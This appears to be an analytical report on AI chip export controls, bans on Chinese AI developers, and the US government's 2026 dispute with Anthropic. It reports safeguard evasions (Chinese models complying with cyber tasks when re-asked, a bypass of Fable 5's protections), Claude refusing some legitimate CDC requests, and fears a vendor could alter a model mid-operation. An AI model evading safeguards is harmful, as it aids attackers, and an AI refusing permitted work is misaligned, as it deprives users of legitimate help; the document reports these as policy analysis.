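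The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips, such as the H200, with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The exporter must also show that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number of units that American customers have received.

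The bureau also prohibits military use and requires Chinese buyers to screen their own customers. These conditions assume that officials can tell a safe Chinese company from a dangerous one, an assumption largely absent from the national restriction of 2022 and 2023.

On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). But the number of licensed buyers was growing, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026).

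The small number is poor evidence of American caution. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Even if all had been as weak as the H20, their combined TPP would have been about 2.1 billion, more than two and a half times the limit that the AI Diffusion Rule set for Poland. If all had been H200s, the total would have been about 18 times that limit. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* says, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The figure he gave Congress could still be accurate, because a licence to ship chips doesn't oblige anyone to buy them.

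Much of the delay came from Beijing. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. According to reports in early 2026, China had approved some H200 imports. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026) suggests that Chinese officials were weighing their developers' demand for the best chips available against their chipmakers' need for customers. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). The United States reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

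### Did the United States trade its controls away?

Negotiations between the United States and China changed between April and July 2025. China had restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets, and Lutnick said that the H20 decision was part of the resulting deal. His statement is unusually direct evidence of bargaining because he was the official responsible for export controls. China's capability did not fall during those months, and nobody in Washington claimed that its aims had become friendlier.

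The suspension of another rule is hard to explain by either capability or intent. On 30 September 2025 the US government extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. Trump met Xi Jinping a month later, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) then suspended the extension until November 2026. China suspended some of its newest controls on rare earths for a similar period. Ownership by a blacklisted company would be just as dangerous after the meeting as before it.

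The H200 decision fits bargaining less well. If Trump offered the chips as a concession, China was slow to accept it. The 25 per cent fee suggests a simpler interest in revenue, and Nvidia had lobbied for the sales. The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* (2026) connects the approval with Trump's close relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The new case-by-case review applies to buyers in China and Macau but not to the rest of group D:5, so an exporter might get approval to send an H200 to China but not to South Sudan. This exception seems to reflect commercial interest, since China has the most customers in the group, even though it is also by far the most capable member and few American officials think it the most benign.

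There is still a serious argument that the H200 decision was about capability. David Sacks, then Trump's main adviser on AI, argued that if Chinese developers could buy American chips, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would have less reason to catch up with Nvidia. The United States would give up some of its current advantage to protect its future one. By this logic, Chinese progress could also lead to looser controls, because there is less point in withholding a chip that the buyer will soon be able to make.

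The conditions support this argument to some extent. The bureau wrote that they should keep the destination country's computing power from exceeding "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", which is a concern about relative power. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits, so Chinese buyers would stay about a generation behind. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, had rejected this approach in September 2022, when he said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. The two administrations could have feared the same Chinese capability but disagreed about how to limit it.

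But officials could have made Sacks's argument just as well in April 2025, when the administration restricted the H20, though Huawei's progress since then may have persuaded some of them. His argument also doesn't require a fee, and it holds only if Chinese companies switch back to American chips, which Beijing's reluctance made less likely. The limit of half the American volume applies to each product separately, so a Chinese developer could buy several kinds of chip and get more computing power than any single limit suggests.

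Perceived intent better explains what stayed the same. Through every reversal, companies in American partner countries such as Germany could buy chips that Chinese companies could not. A few officials could bargain over the H20 because others had already decided that selling it to China should require permission. Distrust of China explains well why the controls exist, but a constant level of distrust cannot explain why they loosened in July and December 2025.

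### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies had meanwhile got round the limits on buying chips by renting them. The 2023 rule covered datacentres that Chinese companies owned abroad, but did not clearly cover a Malaysian company that bought chips and rented out the computing power. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such remote access supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power.

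On 19 November 2026 a new rule closed much of this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a datacentre anywhere in the world if they know the datacentre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. That is roughly the computing power of 750 H100s or H200s, according to a calculation that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the total can include linked datacentres, and that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

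This rule combines capability and customer identity more plainly than earlier rules. It limits Chinese customers to renting a small amount of computing power but sets no limit for American customers. The exception for recommender systems adds a third condition, the purpose of the work, because the same chips could also train a frontier model.

The bureau also required licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing the risk of smuggling, but exempted companies based in the United States. Like the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau repealed at the same time, the new list restricts countries that the US government does not regard as enemies. But the list is much shorter and names places where officials think chips have leaked, so it is more specifically about enforcement.

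Trade bargaining does not easily explain the timing of the restrictions. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that they came in the same week as a planned visit by Trump to China, and that American officials were preparing for a Chinese response. If Trump had only wanted a pleasant summit, he would have waited. He might have wanted something to trade away there, but a formal rule with a long public comment period is poorly suited to that purpose.

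Disagreement within the government may be a better explanation. The bureau's own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) suggests this reflects a split between agencies, and notes that the bureau used to say its controls did not cover renting out computing power. The bureau had been approving H200s, but it issued a stricter rule that other officials had written. If the policy depends on which agency has the president's support, it can change even when China and the administration's overall opinion of China stay the same.

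A scandal also made inaction harder. Huang resigned from Nvidia days before the rule appeared, amid allegations connected with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company being investigated for possibly diverting chips to China. He later returned with Trump's help. The estimate that a quarter of China's computing power came from rented chips was already public, so the scandal may have affected the rule's timing more than its contents.

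As of late November 2026, Nvidia could still apply to sell H200s to buyers in China. A rule gave datacentres that rented large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies until February 2027 to get a licence or stop, and the public could comment on it until 19 January. Congress was considering whether to require makers of advanced chips to verify where their products end up, a requirement Nvidia opposed.

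## Why have the United States and its allies restricted Chinese AI developers?

Chip controls treat nearly all Chinese companies alike, so they reveal little about why governments single out particular developers. Measures against named companies are better evidence, and DeepSeek allows the clearest before-and-after comparison. On 20 January 2025, it released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. By February, several governments had banned it, although its owner, home government and stated aim of building AGI had not changed since December.

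### The bans that followed R1

| Date (2025) | Who acted | Restriction | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 January | US Navy | No use by personnel | Security and ethical concerns about the model's origin and use |
| 30 January | Italy's data protection authority | No processing of Italian users' data | Inadequate answers about what DeepSeek collected and where it went |
| 31 January | Taiwan | No use by government agencies or critical infrastructure | Data crossing borders and leaking |
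| 31 January | Texas | No use on state devices | Data harvesting and infiltration by the Communist Party |
| 4 February | Australia | Removal from government systems and devices | Unacceptable security risk |
| Early February | South Korean ministries | No access from work computers | Possible leaks of sensitive information |
| 10–11 February | New York and Virginia | No use on state devices | Surveillance, censorship and data security |
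| 15 February | South Korea's privacy regulator | No new downloads of the app | Failure to comply with privacy law |
| March | Parts of the US Commerce Department | No use on official devices | Protection of the department's information systems |

R1 raised outsiders' opinion of DeepSeek's engineers, and within a week it took the company's free app to the top of Apple's American download chart. V3, which DeepSeek had released in December, was already close to the best American models of its type but brought no such bans. That suggests the app's popularity mattered more than the model's quality, though the two releases were only weeks apart and governments may have been slow to notice V3.

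The reasons officials gave support the same conclusion, since most concern data and none refers to how well R1 could reason. The Texas governor's order against DeepSeek also banned RedNote, a Chinese social media app that was not used for frontier AI. Italy's regulator had blocked ChatGPT, an American product, for about a month in 2023, also over privacy. South Korea's regulator let downloads resume in late April 2025 after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, although the model was no weaker and the company was still Chinese.

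Chinese law also partly explains the bans. Since 2017 the National Intelligence Law has required Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work, which makes a database in China more worrying than one in Canada. But the law alone can't explain the bans, because it was the same before R1 and applies equally to Chinese developers that these governments did not ban by name. It matters more when a company holds more sensitive data about foreigners. The bans therefore seem to roughly follow Singer's multiplication, with the amount of exposed data in place of the model's capability.

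Some of the worry did not depend on bad intentions. In late January 2025, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a DeepSeek database containing users' chat histories. A government could reasonably keep its staff from using DeepSeek because of such carelessness, even if it trusted Beijing.

Governments also differed in how openly they cited nationality. The digital ministry of Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, identified DeepSeek as a Chinese product. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, called his government's approach "country-agnostic". Yet Australia had already restricted Huawei and TikTok, and later that month it banned Kaspersky, a Russian security company. Australia's rule may be neutral as written, but distrust of particular governments probably affects which companies it excludes.

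Governments may still have been worried about DeepSeek's capability. Taking an app off officials' phones does not stop its developer from building a better model, so a government worried about that would use a different measure.

### Who is on the Entity List?

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Anyone who wants to send a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needs a licence, and officials usually refuse it. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that some entries also carry a "Footnote 4" designation, which extends the licence requirement to more foreign-made goods.

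A committee from several departments chooses which organisations to list. It needs specific facts suggesting that an organisation has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or might well do so. This test concerns conduct and sets no minimum level of capability.

The Biden administration added Zhipu and several subsidiaries to the US Entity List in mid-January 2025, a few days before DeepSeek released R1. The official reason was that they advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. The official reason combines Zhipu's capability ("advanced" research) with a belief about the research's purpose, but the public notice gave no details of any military project. Zhipu's origins at Tsinghua University and its state-backed investors may have made that belief easier to hold.

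In March 2025 the Trump administration added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, to its export control list. According to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*, a US government committee judged that the academy had developed large AI models and advanced chips for military purposes. The academy said it was shocked that a private non-profit institution could be listed. DeepSeek, by then the most famous AI developer in China, was not in the same batch, according to Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes*. This suggests that officials were not listing developers in order of capability.

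Diplomacy later turned out to be a major reason for the omission. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the list in 2025, but the Commerce Department never published DeepSeek's entry. A senior State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence operations and of using shell companies to seek restricted chips. Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau runs the list, reportedly wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. The department added no one to the list for over a year after October 2025.

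The committee's decision suggests that the American government distrusted both DeepSeek and Zhipu, and that Zhipu's case happened to be ready before the trade truce. A researcher who compared only the published entries would conclude that the government trusted DeepSeek more.

| Developer | Recent capability | Entity List in late November 2026 | Other American measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
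| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model on cyber tasks in June 2026 | On the list since January 2025 | Accused of distillation |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the frontier in spring 2026 | Not on it, despite the committee's approval | Bans on official devices; accused of distillation |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by September | Not on it | Threat of listing; accused of distillation |
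| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max, previewed in July 2026 | Parent not on it; a Singapore subsidiary is | Pentagon's military-company list; accused of distillation |

*As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports Moonshot's rankings from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. If capability were the test, those rankings would have justified listing Moonshot at least as much as Zhipu. MiniMax and StepFun, two smaller Chinese developers that the American government has accused of copying, are not on the list either.

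The United States resumed adding companies to its blacklist on 23 November 2026, when it listed seven in Southeast Asia. The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* identifies one as Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, and several others as affiliates of Megaspeed, the cloud company at the centre of the Nvidia scandal. The stated concern was that the companies might divert advanced chips. *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, notes that the rule described no specific violation by Apex, and Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted a controlled chip. The listing is better evidence of US concern about access to computing power than of concern about Alibaba's models.

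The Pentagon also added Alibaba to a separate list of "Chinese military companies" in June 2026, along with the carmaker BYD, according to *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (Frontado, 2026). BYD's inclusion shows that the list extends well beyond AI. Alibaba and Baidu rejected the label, according to *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026). In late October a federal judge ruled for Alibaba and blocked some of the Pentagon's restrictions.

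### How far behind are the Chinese models?

Two government bodies publish regular tests: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain. Both estimate a model's lag by finding an older American model with similar performance. A six-month lag means a Chinese model performs about as well as a leading model released six months before it.

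| Model | Tester | What it tested | Estimated lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | AISI | Cyber, in internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | A broad set of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Attack on a simulated company network | Just under 7 months |

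The British figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months. That range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they rest on fewer tests. The network also had no defenders, so little can be inferred from the result about attacks on a well-protected company.

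A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched models from February, but in April two American models had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading models. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks that tested turning known software flaws into working attacks, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20.

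The two governments test for somewhat different things. AISI's July analysis is about open-weight models, and its concern would apply equally to an American one. CAISI also examines Chinese models for political content, as the White House directed in its action plan. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that in CAISI's September 2025 tests, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did.

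CAISI found that DeepSeek lagged on performance, cost, security and adoption, but in the same evaluation it warned of risks to national security. In November it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet. The model's release does not seem to have caused anything like the wave of bans that followed DeepSeek's R1, and Moonshot's app was far less famous than DeepSeek's.

By late November 2026, the gap between the leading American and Chinese models appeared to be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the leading American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the leading Chinese model 47, and that the lag might reach nine months, although a change in the index's method accounts for some of the difference. The United States tightened its restrictions that month. If it were responding only to relative capability,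 it should have felt less pressure to act, unless officials were still responding to Kimi K3's success in July.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is a standard technique that developers often use to make small, cheap versions of their own models. American developers object when a competitor violates their terms of use by collecting their models' answers on a huge scale through false accounts.

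In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It linked more than 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot. In September it reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, some of which it attributed to Alibaba and Zhipu. Anthropic competes with these companies and is the main source for these counts, which outsiders can't easily check.

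The White House took up the case against Moonshot in July, about a week after Kimi K3 set off a fall in American technology shares. TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 and of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, then said that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table".

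The quality of Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, is a more likely reason for the threat coming in July than the company's bad behaviour alone, because Anthropic had publicly accused Moonshot of the same kind of conduct five months earlier. Kratsios claimed to have new evidence about Fable 5, which could have made the conduct look worse, but officials would probably have cared less about it if Kimi K3 had been mediocre.

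The fullest official account is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a September advisory. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, and claims that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The agencies think the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them. Although the agencies object to the companies' conduct, their stated concern is for American technological leadership, so the harm they fear is a loss of relative capability.

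Some details of the distillation accusation are doubtful. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list of models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, eight months after R1. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and got the dates wrong. The discrepancy doesn't refute the general accusation, but DeepSeek could not have trained the original R1 by distilling models that did not yet exist.

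Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. This is a narrower claim than denying that it ever trained on Claude's answers, so both sides could be partly right. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures. The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates* reports that the ministry also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and called the American position a double standard.

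Chinese officials were more flexible in private. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a July meeting in Chengdu where they defended distillation as normal and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. The investigation also found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for Chinese manufacturers. This fits the American accusation but doesn't prove it, because a company can distil a model it owns or has permission to use.

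The United States had not listed Moonshot or DeepSeek by late November, despite Bessent's threat. The September advisory mostly recommends that American developers watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence, and subtly alter the answers they send to suspected copiers. These private defences may have had more effect than the government's threats. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that better safeguards were one reason Zhipu fell behind schedule with GLM-5.5, its next flagship. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards also slowed that company, which began distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

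### Did open release reassure anyone?

All the main Chinese developers have released open-weight models, which people can run without sending anything to China. This evidently satisfied many users, since CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January and September 2025. AISI lists benefits of open weights, including privacy, lower costs and safety research that requires access to the weights. It tested DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models as open-weight models and didn't treat their nationality as the problem.

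Open release makes a dangerous capability harder to contain. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor users and block those who use it to attack others. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards. The safeguards on recent Chinese models were weak even before anyone removed them. V4 Pro sometimes refused AISI's cyber tasks but usually complied when testers asked again, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop testers from using it for offensive operations.

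Western security agencies have become more worried as the open models have improved. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, discusses a warning issued that June by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In his reading, the agencies no longer think powerful offensive tools can be restricted to well-meaning users, in large part because of freely available models.

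Open release is also weak evidence of a developer's intentions. A company that wanted to conduct surveillance could still release its model openly to win customers, though it might be reluctant to give up control over how people use it. And whatever DeepSeek's intentions are, it can't recall V4 Pro if it later agrees with a foreign government that the model is too dangerous.

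## Why did the United States restrict Anthropic, one of its own developers?

Distrust of Beijing could explain at least part of what the US government did to DeepSeek and Zhipu, but not the two measures it took in 2026 against Anthropic, a San Francisco company that supports export controls on China. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control. In June the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

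The first measure had little to do with how powerful Anthropic's models were, but the second would probably not have happened if the models had been weaker.

### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had only the written policy to rely on, because it could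 neither see how the military used Claude nor intervene.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

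Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. As Lin pointed out in the order, the first threat treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential. The threats are easier to reconcile as bargaining, since either would end the Pentagon's dependence on a supplier that could refuse its terms.

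Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation of 3 March was narrower and covered only what Anthropic supplied to the Pentagon, directly or through contractors.

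### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a system |
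| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Status in late November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force; Anthropic wants the full court to rehear the case |

The government justified the restriction with a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations because Anthropic had insisted on its terms, asked for a say in operational decisions, become hostile in the press, and questioned the use of Claude in an actual operation.

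The claim that Anthropic could disable Claude failed in the California case. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't access a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, which left only its argument that it could not trust Anthropic.

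Lin suspended the government's actions in March, and in August she found that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She thought that officials' conduct cast doubt on their fears. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes Michael's response to the ruling, that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", which was true under the second law.

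The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing the Pentagon's choice of AI during a war. The United States had gone to war with Iran within days of the dispute.

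At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A supplier that had refused two uses might later refuse a third. Mearsheimer makes a similar argument about states, but a state can't replace a powerful neighbour, whereas the Pentagon could buy from another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer said the Pentagon should have done that and taken no further action.

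In September the majority held that FASCSA does not require bad intent. The judges read "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something, without implying deceit, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account by a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. What mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been worried about "nefarious actors" who work by deception, and that Anthropic had openly written its limits into a contract.

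The two courts disagreed less about Anthropic's intentions than the results suggest. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the appeals court did not dispute either Lin's view that the older law requires a bad motive or her conclusion that Anthropic had none.

The appeals ruling considered willingness as well as capability. Almost any supplier can withhold something, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without protection. Anthropic differed from other AI suppliers in its willingness to refuse, and Henderson described the majority's test as covering a contractor that is "willing and able" to enforce its limits. The majority also relied on evidence of how Anthropic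 and Claude might behave. Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though they were using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic fixed the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

The government's better argument concerns training. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports the majority's conclusion that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't change the model afterwards. A developer trains its model to refuse certain requests, and those refusals reflect the developer's values, so some of its intentions become part of the product. An aircraft maker's opinions, by contrast, don't affect how its aircraft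 fly. The military can test a model for these refusals before installing it, and Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why testing would be inadequate.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

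### Did Anthropic's refusal cause the designation, or its criticism?

Claude's capability explains why the Pentagon cared about the terms, but not why it blacklisted the company. Michael's memorandum describes the risk as growing over the stages of a negotiation and doesn't mention any improvement in the model. OpenAI's models were about as capable, yet OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

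Lin attributed the designation to Anthropic's public criticism, while the majority on the appeals court in Washington found no causal link to anything Anthropic had said in public and attributed it to the failed negotiations. The government's file on the case includes Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Its inclusion shows an interest in Anthropic's declared intentions, but the Pentagon had demanded "all lawful uses" months before the essay appeared in January.

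Anthropic's refusal explains why it lost its military contracts, but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which has no use for autonomous weapons, also had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from buying it for their own purposes. The breadth of the ban suggests punishment, as does the language of both announcements. Trump attacked Anthropic's politics, and Hegseth attacked its links with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with risks from AI among other causes.

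Amodei also blamed politics, writing in a memorandum to his staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation, and had kept to its limits. The government later cited this memorandum in court as a reason for distrust, but the press published it on 4 March, after the formal designation. The memorandum is better evidence of Amodei's opinion than of the government's motives. No politically friendly supplier has refused the same clause, so nobody knows how the administration would treat one that did.

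The Pentagon's defenders put more weight on reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued for the America First Policy Institute that Lin had paid too little attention to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That concern is reasonable for an army at war, but it supports dropping the supplier more than it supports a boycott. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November a think tank aligned with Trump went further, urging the court not to rehear the case and citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world. Anthropic makes those statements partly to show that it is responsible, but the think tank used them as evidence against it.

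### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 but considered it too dangerous for general release. It gave access to a few dozen security companies, large technology companies and government agencies so they could fix their software before attackers found the flaws. Mondaq's *License To Model* says Mythos reportedly found weaknesses in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the unrestricted model could find previously unknown flaws and write working code to exploit them.

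On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which was essentially Mythos with safeguards for public use. An American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards that could give ordinary users the cyber abilities Anthropic had tried to withhold. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* attributes the warning to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to its models, so it had little to gain from a shutdown.

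The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. American export law allows this because it treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). A Canadian engineer at Anthropic's head office would therefore have needed a licence to use a model that American colleagues could use freely.

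Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the "is-informed" letter, a notice that one company needs a licence for particular exports. Using this kind of letter meant the department did not have to publish a general rule. The letter cited one power to impose temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security and another covering goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

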